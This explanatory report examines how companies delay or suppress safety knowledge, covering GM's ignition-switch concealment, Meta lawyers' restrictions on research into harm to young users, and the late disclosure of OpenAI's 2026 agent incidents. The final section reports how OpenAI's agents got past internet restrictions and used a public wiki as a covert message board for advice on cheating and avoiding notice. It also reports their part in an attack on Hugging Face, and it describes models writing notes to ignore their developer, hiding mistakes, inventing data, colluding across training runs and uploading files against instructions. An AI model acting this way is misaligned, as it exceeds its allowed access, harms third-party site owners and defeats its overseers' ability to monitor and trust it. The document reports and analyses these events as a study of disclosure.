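In September 2015 GM signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company keeps its promises. Congress had set no criminal penalty for reporting a defect late, so prosecutors charged GM with scheming to conceal facts from a regulator and with wire fraud, or using electronic communications to deceive people for money. Preet Bharara, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, said his office applied the laws "as we find them, not as we wish they might be", Courthouse News reported. GM forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor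 for three years. The wire fraud charge covered about 800 used cars with the faulty switch that dealers sold after GM certified that the cars had passed a check of the ignition system.

### Was there a cover-up?

*Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), from NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors, says that Valukas found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up and cleared Barra and Millikin. But he told the Senate subcommittee that he had left the question of criminal culpability to government officials, and perhaps judges and juries. GM dismissed 15 employees, including a senior lawyer.

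The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called Valukas's report a whitewash. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014), the group complained that he had ignored 2,004 claims of death and injury in the recalled models and had not asked why GM chose the short plunger in 2001, when it already had a longer design. The 2,004 claims are weaker evidence than they appear, because they include claims with any cause and GM had reported them to NHTSA. The complaint about 2001 is more serious, since that choice created the fault. The group also pointed out that GM had lost a 1976 case in which a judge treated stalling as a safety hazard, so GM should have seen the danger even without knowing about the airbag connection.

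Valukas was not neutral either, since his law firm represented GM and the 2015 agreement names him among the company's attorneys. But the agreement also credits GM with a "swift and robust internal investigation" and with giving prosecutors a steady flow of facts, so the firm's work seems to have helped the criminal case.

The facts GM admitted, included in the Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015), support Valukas's conclusion for most of the period up to 2011. The main exception is the bulletin from which a manager omitted the word "stall" to avoid the regulator's notice. He does not seem to have known about the airbags at the time, so he was hiding a stalling problem and not the deadlier defect.

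The conclusion is much harder to defend for the period from spring 2012 to February 2014, which the concealment charge covers. By then the safety director, the lawyer who advised on recalls and several investigators knew that the switch could disable airbags. In 2005 the investigators had promptly taken the less serious stalling problem to the weekly review, the first stage of the recall process. Now they kept the airbag problem "offline", meeting at long intervals to work out a remedy, secure parts and prepare a full explanation for NHTSA and the public. In October 2012 GM staff, including the safety director, described the company's recall process to NHTSA as prompt and did not mention the switch.

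In November 2013, two days after the switch finally entered that process, GM told the regulator that the later stages took 13 days on average. For the switch, they took almost three months. During those months GM kept a known danger secret. This was outright suppression, though some of the people involved probably thought of it as careful preparation.

The agreement avoided a trial, so no court tested this account, and GM had strong reasons to settle. But the company accepted the facts as true and promised not to contradict them. Michigan Public (2015) quotes the transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, as saying that GM "actively concealed the truth", while Barra told staff that GM's cooperation had persuaded prosecutors to defer prosecution.

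The legal duty to report fell on GM as a company, and no employee could report a defect to NHTSA until the three vice presidents had voted that it existed. As long as the people who knew kept the switch off the committee's agenda, there was no vote and no report. Laws that require AI developers to report incidents also have to settle when a company counts as knowing something. NHTSA dealt with this problem in the consent order by forbidding GM to delay a recall meeting on the grounds that it had not yet found the exact cause or a remedy. Most of GM's promises in the order ran for three years, but this one has no end date.

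## Meta: lawyers' review of research on harm to young users

Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, posted findings on internal message boards that many colleagues could read. After an employee leaked some of that research in 2021, Meta limited what researchers could study and who could see the results. Former researchers say that company lawyers also blocked studies and had findings deleted. Meta says that its lawyers only gave advice, and courts have disagreed about whether it may keep that advice secret. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle claims by most US states, which accused it of hiding risks to young people.

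### The 2021 leak and the rules that followed

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager, had copied before leaving the company. She testified to the Senate the next month. In one internal survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The company replied that the research covered 12 problems, and that for each of the other 11, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These answers show how teenagers think Instagram affects them, which may differ from its actual effect.

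Meta then changed how it handled research. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025), a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, recalled that Meta told researchers how to write reports to limit the company's risk and closed off the internal groups where teams had shared data. According to a letter from senators of both parties, published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2025), a "Social Issues Protocol" required staff to get an extra review before studying subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying.

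In an internal question-and-answer sheet, Meta said it now had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics and populations". Meta told the *Washington Post* that the changes were meant to make research accurate and to get its findings into product decisions. Cayce Savage, another former researcher, said managers and a company lawyer told her the changes were meant to protect staff if their work leaked. An extra review could serve both purposes, so its effect on the studies matters more than the stated reasons.

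### What the researchers told the Senate

Six current and former Meta researchers took their complaints to Congress in 2025. Two of them, Sattizahn and Savage, testified on September 9 at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing *Hidden Harms* (2025). Most of their testimony concerned Meta's virtual reality (VR) headsets, which let people meet and play in simulated spaces, rather than Instagram.

In Sattizahn's first studies of the safety of VR users, 44% of users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness (39%) to physical sexual advances (14%). Harm in VR caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. According to Sattizahn, Meta then removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to have. It also told him to describe the harms as common to the whole industry and not to name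 Meta.

If Sattizahn's account is right, Meta used all three kinds of suppression. Dropping the questions was strategic ignorance, and describing Meta's results as an industry problem was soft suppression. He alleged outright suppression, saying that the company had recordings and notes destroyed. He also said that lawyers had to approve researchers' plans, data and reports at every stage, and that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

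Cayce Savage was the only researcher at Meta who specialised in young people's use of VR. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, she told senators that lawyers had stopped her from studying why so many underage children were in VR, what harms they encountered and how to prevent those harms. At the time, Meta was preparing to lower the headset's minimum age from 13 to 10. She asked to do research with children under 13 for that project, but the lawyers never allowed it. She turned instead to public app reviews, where users described bullying and the sexual abuse of children, though reviews can't be used to measure how often these things happen.

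According to the senators' letter, another whistleblower described a similar limit on surveys, saying that researchers could not ask teenagers anything that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. Body image was the subject of the most damaging figure in the 2021 leak. The senators also allege that Meta used attorney-client privilege to conceal research.

### Meta's answer

Meta told the *Washington Post* that the researchers had "stitched together" a few examples to fit a false story. It said it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13 and had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022. According to Meta, lawyers offer suggestions but never edit results, and research leaders decide which studies to do.

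Savage agreed that there was no blanket ban and that Meta had done safety research, since Sattizahn had done much of it himself. But she pointed out that Meta had approved and then cancelled Project Horton, a study she had proposed to find better ways to detect users' ages. The company said that it was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage replied that the parental controls were already public when Meta approved the study, and that she had proposed the study because children often give false birth dates.

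The count of 180 studies shows that Meta did not stop all research on harm, but not whether lawyers steered studies away from the worst harms. That is because a survey of rudeness in VR and a survey of child abuse in VR would each count as one study.

In the most serious accusation, Sattizahn said that his team learned during an interview in Germany of underage children who had faced demands for sex acts and nude photos, and that Meta told him to erase the evidence. Savage added that the interview was with a mother, who had consented, and that her elder son spoke about a younger child's use of the headset. Meta did not directly dispute the events. It said that any deletion would have been to comply with US and European privacy laws, which require companies to delete information from children under 13 if they lack a parent's consent.

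Savage argued that these laws did not apply, because nobody had interviewed the child or collected details such as an address. She isn't a lawyer, and European privacy law is broader than she suggested, since it can cover information that someone else supplies about an identifiable child. Even so, Meta could have complied with the law by deleting the family's details and keeping an anonymous note of what had happened.

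### The halted study of people who left Facebook

In November 2025, Reuters reported on a filing by US school districts that were suing Meta and other social media companies. According to the filing, Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020, before the leak, on a project code-named Mercury that studied the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

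A test like this is better evidence of cause than the survey in the Haugen leak, because people changed their behaviour and then reported how they felt. According to the filing, Meta called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. One employee wrote that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that staying quiet would be like tobacco companies keeping what they knew about cigarettes to themselves. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

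Meta's objection has some merit. Participants knew they had left Facebook, so those who had read that it was bad for them may have expected to feel better and reported that they did. But every experiment of this kind has that problem, and outside economists had published one. In 2020 Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported that people they paid to leave Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier than a comparison group. Meta could have published its result with a warning about expectations, or paid for a longer study. The asbestos companies had the same options when they called Gardner's mouse tumours inconclusive.

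The study mattered mainly as evidence of what Meta's own staff believed. Scientists had other ways to get evidence like its findings, and a week without Facebook shows little about teenagers on Instagram.

### The fight over four documents

Much of the evidence about the lawyers' role comes from the researchers' memories, but four documents record it directly. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had broken a consumer protection law. Meta handed over documents in discovery, then took back four of them, saying they contained lawyers' advice. The District asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that Meta could not take them back.

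The documents are messages between Meta researchers, dated November 2022 to July 2023, that relay what lawyers had told them. Williams read them in private and described them in the D.C. Superior Court's October 23, 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

| Documents | What they record |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Advice to remove parts of research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them |
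| 3 | Lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of lawsuits |
| 4 | Advice about a presentation for executives on the harmful content that teenagers saw |

The District first argued that Meta had lost the privilege through its public statements. In October 2021, after the Haugen leak, Meta's head of global affairs denied that the company had buried research it had commissioned. Williams rejected this argument because the denial had not revealed any legal advice. Meta's researchers had not revealed any either when they answered general questions under oath.

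The crime-fraud exception was more successful. In D.C. courts it covers crime, fraud and other misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Williams noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work in order to reduce Meta's liability. By then, a federal court in California was already handling a large group of lawsuits over harm to young users. Williams found probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds, to believe Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability in those lawsuits, and she ordered the company to hand over the documents within seven days.

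Williams stressed in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta had committed misconduct. Probable cause is also a lower standard than the one Gehan applied to the tobacco companies. Meta responded that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

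Meta asked Williams to reconsider. She refused on January 5, 2026, and criticised the company for trying to use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages, according to Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026). Her second reason was that the messages were "direct evidence that Meta engaged in a consumer fraud". The quotation appears in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, filed in support of Meta.

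### Two California courts disagree

Within ten days, two California courts had reviewed the same four documents and refused to apply the crime-fraud exception. On January 12, the federal judge overseeing discovery in the combined lawsuits ruled that the documents stayed privileged (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). He had read sworn statements from the employees involved, which Williams had declined to consider. He found no lasting alteration of evidence, because the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both existed.

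For documents 1 and 2, the judge found that researchers had discussed a possible change to a study proposal but never made it. Meta had given its opponents seven versions of the study, according to EDRM's *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (2026). ("Spoliation" is the legal term for destroying or altering evidence.) The ruling allowed the plaintiffs to try again with better evidence.

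On January 15, a state court in Los Angeles went further, holding that the privilege covers lawyers' advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish the findings, provided nobody destroys evidence about the research or conceals it in litigation. Opponents can tell a jury what a company studied and that it did not publish the results, but they cannot read the legal advice behind those choices.

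The courts differed mainly over what counts as misconduct. Williams asked whether the lawyers' advice aimed to obscure Meta's liability, a test that could apply to a lawyer who steers researchers away from studying a danger. The California judges asked whether any evidence had disappeared. A company can apply their test in advance much more easily, because staff can check whether they have kept every version of a study.

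Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's orders before the case went to trial. The court declined on July 16, 2026, without deciding that she was right. It said it could step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The August settlement then resolved the District's lawsuit, according to a statement from its attorney general reposted as Congress Heights on the Rise's *Meta Will Pay Up to $17.1 Billion for Exploiting Kids* (2026), so no trial in that case will decide whether the advice had furthered a fraud.

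### What lawyers may do to research now

To apply the rulings to the solvent maker from the earlier examples, suppose that customers are already suing it and a company lawyer gives its scientists one of the following pieces of advice.

| Lawyer's advice | In the California courts | Before Judge Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Don't start the rat study | The advice stays secret | Opponents may get to read it if it aimed to limit liability |
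| Reword the draft and keep the old version | The advice stays secret, but opponents can get both versions | Opponents may get to read it if it aimed to limit liability |
| Don't publish the study | The advice stays secret, but opponents can get the study | She did not rule on this |
| Shred the data | The advice loses protection if evidence is destroyed | The advice would very probably lose protection |

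In May 2026, Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, applied the rule in the second row of the table. Meta's in-house lawyers had urged the company to alter a set of slides. Kang kept the lawyers' messages secret but ordered Meta to produce the original slides, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

The courts decided who may read the advice, not whether following it was acceptable. A company that follows a lawyer's advice to drop a warning from its research, and then tells customers that its product is safe, can still lose a consumer protection case. The rulings come from trial courts, so other judges need not follow them.

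Privilege also doesn't cover everything a lawyer says. In August 2026 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge overseeing the federal lawsuits, ruled that Meta could not broadly use privilege to stop a former employee from testifying that in-house lawyers had interfered with his research. According to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight*, she said lawyers who give business advice cannot keep it secret merely because it involves risk. But she ruled that some of the communications were privileged and questioned whether his testimony was relevant.

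The California test does not cover advice that persuades scientists to drop a study before it starts. There are then no findings to destroy, so the advice stays secret and the company never learns what the study would have found. Document 3, on blocking research, comes closest to this problem, and the California courts protected it along with the others.

### The Chamber of Commerce's argument

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, argued that lawyers need this latitude. They wrote in their brief that lawyers routinely warn staff that opponents may one day read what they write. For example, a lawyer may ask an engineer not to present a guess as the company's conclusion, or not to write "this is negligence" in notes. Such advice makes it harder to prove a case against the company, so a rule against "obscuring"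 liability could expose almost all legal advice of this kind.

They also objected to Williams's second reason. Opponents often accuse companies of fraud, and if a message lost protection merely because it was relevant to the accusation, companies would lose the privilege when they most needed it. They predicted that companies would then stop asking lawyers for advice and "self-censor" what they wrote. A company unsure of its privilege might also settle a weak case against it to avoid a fight over its lawyers' messages.

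This defence works well for advice about wording. A researcher who uses a survey to claim that Instagram "causes" depression has made a mistake, and a lawyer who points it out improves the report. The defence is much weaker for advice to remove a finding because investigators could use it, since the finding might be correct. Even advice about wording can easily hide a danger, as General Motors' training materials show.

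The brief also assumes that companies will meet their legal obligations in litigation. Doing so protects plaintiffs, who can demand every draft, but does not help parents deciding whether to buy a child a headset, who will see only what the company publishes.

### The 2026 trials

Juries in two states ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors ordered it to pay $375 million after finding that it had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. In August, the judge in that case ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*). Meta said it had been open about the difficulty of removing harmful content and would appeal.

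A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June, as CNBC's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* (2026) reports. Meta appealed in July.

The third trial began in Oakland on August 18, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey representing a larger group of states. They alleged that Meta's internal research had linked Instagram to depression, anxiety and poor body image among young people, and that the company publicly played down the risks (Fortune, 2026). The privacy group EPIC noted that the states relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained through discovery.

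The states used this material mainly to show a gap between what Meta knew and what it said. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that internal studies found young users had harmful experiences much more often than Meta publicly acknowledged. The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudges teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it publicly when few teenagers used it (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Mosseri defended the company's record on child safety.

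Meta settled with the states on August 26, before the jury reached a verdict, and has denied their allegations. It agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. Its 2025 revenue was $201 billion, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), so the payments average less than 1% of that revenue a year. The judge has approved the deal, according to AEI, a think tank. Thousands of lawsuits by families and school districts continue.

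Under the settlement, an independent auditor will have wide access to information and may report concerns to the states, and Meta may not make misleading statements about safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Meta will also set up an independent research foundation and share consenting users' data with it.

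### Do companies learn to stop studying harm?

Companies may learn from these cases to stop studying harm. Meta paid researchers to study how its products affected teenagers, a leak embarrassed the company, and states then used the research against it in court. This is the "penalty for knowledge" that Wagner described in the chemical industry.

Meta's conduct is the best evidence that publicity and litigation can each discourage research, as both seem to have done there. Meta tightened its rules after the 2021 leak, and the researchers say it dropped questions because the answers would be risky to have. The documents that Williams read are harder to dismiss. They show that lawyers, because of lawsuits, tried to block research on teenagers' mental health.

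But much of the legal case against Meta rested on the difference between its research and its public statements. Publishing the research would still have given plaintiffs evidence of harm, but it would have narrowed that difference and made it much harder to accuse Meta of concealment. Careful lawyers should learn from this not to let a company reassure the public about a risk its own studies confirm, though some will probably conclude that it is simpler not to do the studies.

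Restricting research is riskier than it looks for a company that already employs researchers. In the worked example earlier, never testing was the cheapest policy partly because a study that nobody does cannot leak. But at Meta, the restrictions themselves leaked. Researchers discussed the lawyers' instructions in messages that Meta later had to hand over, and six of them went to Congress. A company that had never hired such researchers would have had fewer people to object, and outsiders would probably not know that it had avoided the question, so it is hard to tell how common such avoidance is. Nobody seems to have measured whether other technology companies cut back their research after the Haugen leak or the 2026 verdicts.

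Companies can also keep doing research but avoid the questions most likely to produce bad news. Savage and Sattizahn described Meta doing something close to this, running safety studies without some of the most important questions. Meta faces the same choice with its AI products. In their letter, the senators cite a Meta survey from as early as December 2023, in which parents wanted more controls over children's use of generative AI, and ask for all the company's research on harm to children from its AI tools.

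The new research foundation could help, because people outside Meta would choose some of the questions. But it will depend on users who agree to share their data, and teenagers who are in trouble online may be less likely to agree.

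## AI agent incidents in 2026: what OpenAI and Anthropic knew and when they said so

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly acted outside the limits the companies had set. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) As with Meta's research on teenagers, the company that made the product also held most of the evidence about it. In the most disputed case, OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki as a message board in May and June. OpenAI did not announce this, and outside researchers published it on September 4. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation.

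A company may announce an incident late because it didn't notice it at first or had no rule about what to announce. The delay becomes outright suppression when people who understand the incident decide to keep it secret. To tell which happened, outsiders need to know when the company noticed. For these incidents, they have to rely on traces on public websites, journalists' unnamed sources and the companies' own accounts. They don't have internal documents like those that lawsuits uncovered at the tobacco companies and GM.

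### The wiki and the Hugging Face break-in

In late August, a small group of researchers was searching the internet for signs of AI agents acting without permission. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader. The researchers found DseWiki, a little-used German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. OpenAI had apparently given its agents research questions, and the agents had used the wiki to share answers and advice on cheating, getting around the company's restrictions and avoiding notice.

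The group found more than 15,000 edits by agents, according to Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. In its own report, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, the group counted about 18,000 posts.

The programmer Simon Willison summarised the group's timeline. Other dates come from letters that Representative Greg Casar (2026) and Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) sent to OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates incidents, covers the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

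| Date in 2026 | What happened | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents made test edits on a public wiki. | The researchers, via Willison |
| May 24 | Agents began posting on DseWiki. | The researchers, via Willison |
| May 26 | Agents first got past OpenAI's barrier to the internet. | Casar, citing the August reports |
| June 21–22 | Internet addresses linked to OpenAI visited DseWiki. | The researchers |
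| June 27 and July 5 | OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity, and testing continued. | Casar, citing the August reports |
| July 8–13 | About 1,200 agents shared a message board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. | METR |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the attack. | Blumenthal |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR published reports on the attack, without the wiki. | The reports |
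| August 31 | OpenAI replied to questions from members of Congress. | Casar |
| September 4 | The researchers and Reuters published the wiki incident. | Reuters |

The May 26 entry is about agents that should have had no internet access, so it does not refer to the wiki. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably allowed the agents on the wiki to read the web but not to post on it.

OpenAI at first declined to comment on findings it had not seen, and complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report. The next day it confirmed that its agents had used wikis as message boards and said that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Nobody now disputes that the agents were OpenAI's, but there is still disagreement about when the company knew and why it kept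 quiet.

### What OpenAI knew before September

The researchers inferred that OpenAI had found the wiki in June because the agents stopped posting soon after the visits of June 21 and 22, as would be expected if someone at the company had discovered the activity and cut off access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, found this convincing and concluded that OpenAI had known about the wiki before the Hugging Face break-in.

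The inference is reasonable, but an internet address identifies a network, not a person. An engineer could have looked at the wiki and blocked it without telling the people who decide what the company discloses. At GM, engineers and lawyers knew important facts about the ignition switch for years before the committee that could order a recall considered them.

Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but others at the company, including legal advisers, resisted. Reuters did not name its sources, so readers cannot judge how much they saw or whether they had a grievance.

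An OpenAI spokesperson answered, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". This denial and the four people's account may both be true, because the company denied that lawyers had discouraged an investigation of the incident, while the four people described resistance to a wider one. If a lawyer did advise against a wider investigation, OpenAI could probably claim attorney-client privilege over the advice, as Meta did, so outsiders may never learn exactly what the lawyers said.

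OpenAI gave two reasons for its silence. The spokesperson said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that break-in. In its September 5 statement acknowledging the incident, covered by Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), OpenAI said it had treated the incident as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed. Misalignment is AI behaviour that goes against what the developer or user intended.

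The first reason is a fair defence of the technical report of August 26, since a report on one break-in need not cover every earlier problem. But the two episodes seem connected. Mowshowitz noted that the wiki posts showed where a prefix came from that agents later used in their messages on the July board. The wiki also showed that agents would set up a shared message board while doing harmless research tasks. Readers of the August reports knew only about agents in a hacking test, and many had explained this behaviour as a by-product of testing for hacking skills.

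There is also something to the second reason. By July, OpenAI had published a frank account of an internal model that behaved badly enough for the company to take it offline for a time, which Mowshowitz praised. But the wiki episode took place on other people's websites. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reported that DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. Helmut Leitner, who provides hosting for DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not been in touch. (Reuters could not reach the operator, whom the company may have contacted separately.)

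OpenAI's reply to Congress is harder to defend than its technical report. On August 10, Casar asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. According to Casar, the August 31 reply did not answer these questions. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. If Reuters' sources are right that officials had known for weeks by September 4, they already knew when OpenAI sent the reply.

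The footnote may not refer to the wiki, since OpenAI had already described some earlier incidents from training in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August. If it does, it is a good example of soft suppression, because it technically mentioned the activity but gave members of Congress nothing they could look into. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress.

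OpenAI also said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. That was true, and it could explain some hesitation in June, when the activity might have looked like a nuisance on an obscure website. Even after publication, experts disagreed about how serious the activity was. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, thought the agents' tampering with the site was a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. Reuters later described the conduct as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam.

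The lack of a standard explains OpenAI's silence in August much less well. By then the company was publicly explaining how its agents had secretly communicated with each other, and an earlier case of the same behaviour was obviously relevant. If Reuters' sources are right about when officials learned of the wiki, the silence from mid-August to September 4 was probably outright suppression. For June 22 to mid-August, the evidence is too thin to choose between concealment and a failure to pass the information upwards.

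### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

OpenAI let the outsiders examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. The activity on DseWiki had stopped by about June 22, so the outsiders who knew most about the agents' secret communications had no chance to examine this earlier example. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for starting on June 26, which was the day before the first security alert that Casar mentioned.

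Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had let the investigators see data from only one week. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of July 7 to 13 only. METR described a longer period, but also said that almost all the transcripts it reviewed (records of everything an agent wrote and did during a task) dated from July 7 or later.

The terms also excluded several other subjects:

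- the earlier incidents from training that OpenAI had described at Black Hat
- the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure
- how OpenAI had investigated the incident, and what it planned to fix
- whether the claims in OpenAI's own report and talk were correct

METR stated these limits openly, and OpenAI had agreed in advance to let it do so. OpenAI had the right to remove any other information that was not already public. METR negotiated wording to mark the removals, and wrote at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. For example, OpenAI let METR quote only 30 passages of the agents' private reasoning, citing intellectual property as the reason. METR's confidential report to the company had contained more than 100, and METR paraphrased some of the others in the public version.

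METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. It acknowledged in a footnote that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. The report's factual findings are probably trustworthy, but its praise for OpenAI's openness probably deserves less weight.

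OpenAI deserved some of that praise. It shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited the investigators back, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out. But the three investigators could not read all the data, and they relied heavily on AI agents that METR itself called "often-unreliable". Casar complained that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for releasing the logs.

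The arrangement was much better than the one at Saranac, where the asbestos companies owned the results and tried to hide their edits. OpenAI did not own METR's findings, and METR told readers that OpenAI had made cuts. But a company can keep an awkward episode out of a report without censoring the text, by limiting the dates the report covers. According to Casar, METR listed as an open question whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. If OpenAI's staff had understood what was on the wiki, the company already had part of the answer.

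### OpenAI's reporting framework

Pressure on OpenAI grew after September 4. By September 9, six sets of investigators had traced the agents to more than ten other websites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 and link shorteners run by two universities. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 sites that OpenAI had not disclosed, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify each claim. OpenAI did not directly answer Reuters' question about the number of sites or say why it had kept the activity quiet. It said a broader review had so far found nothing "matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face".

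On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it had promised when it confirmed the wiki incident. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

| Track | When OpenAI will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
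| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Later; Fried and Sabin reported no fixed deadline |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. Security, legal and "responsible-disclosure" obligations can delay the details. In computer security, responsible disclosure usually means telling a system's owner about a vulnerability privately and allowing time for a fix before making it public.

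OpenAI's criteria for what to report are loose. The framework covers misalignment in general, and OpenAI says it favours transparency even when it is unsure how significant an incident is. It also says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until then, OpenAI's staff decide what to report, and no outsider takes part. An employee overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leadership, but that would have been a weak safeguard in August if, as Reuters' sources said, the company kept the wiki secret because its executives were busy with Hugging Face.

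The first six reports, as Fried and Sabin summarised them, described smaller incidents than the Hugging Face attack:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developer's messages, in notes that it used to keep track of long tasks. OpenAI found 27 such notes.
- Models in training aimed to hide their mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model looked for other people's leaked access keys online, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.
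- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user, once in October and once in January.
- Models in supposedly separate training runs exchanged answers through an internal OpenAI system.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting sites despite instructions to use only local files.

OpenAI wrote that it had observed these behaviours in the previous six months, but the October upload was about eleven months before the announcement. Either OpenAI discovered the upload long afterwards, which would be poor detection, or its description was imprecise. The reports still count in OpenAI's favour, because nobody outside the company seems to have known about most of this behaviour. The exception was the internal message board, which OpenAI had discussed at Black Hat.

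The framework might have brought the wiki to light sooner, depending on which track the case was put on. If an OpenAI employee had flagged DseWiki on June 22 and reviewers had classed it as a minor investigation, OpenAI would have had to publish by about July 8, the day agents set up the message board that led to the Hugging Face attack. Publication might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given other researchers a reason to look for similar behaviour. However, the wiki belonged to a third party, and such cases generally go on the slowest track.

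Some delay in telling the public is sensible when publication would reveal a weakness in someone else's website, but that doesn't justify keeping the website's owner waiting. The owner of a small wiki would benefit most from learning quickly who was filling it with posts and whom to ask to stop.

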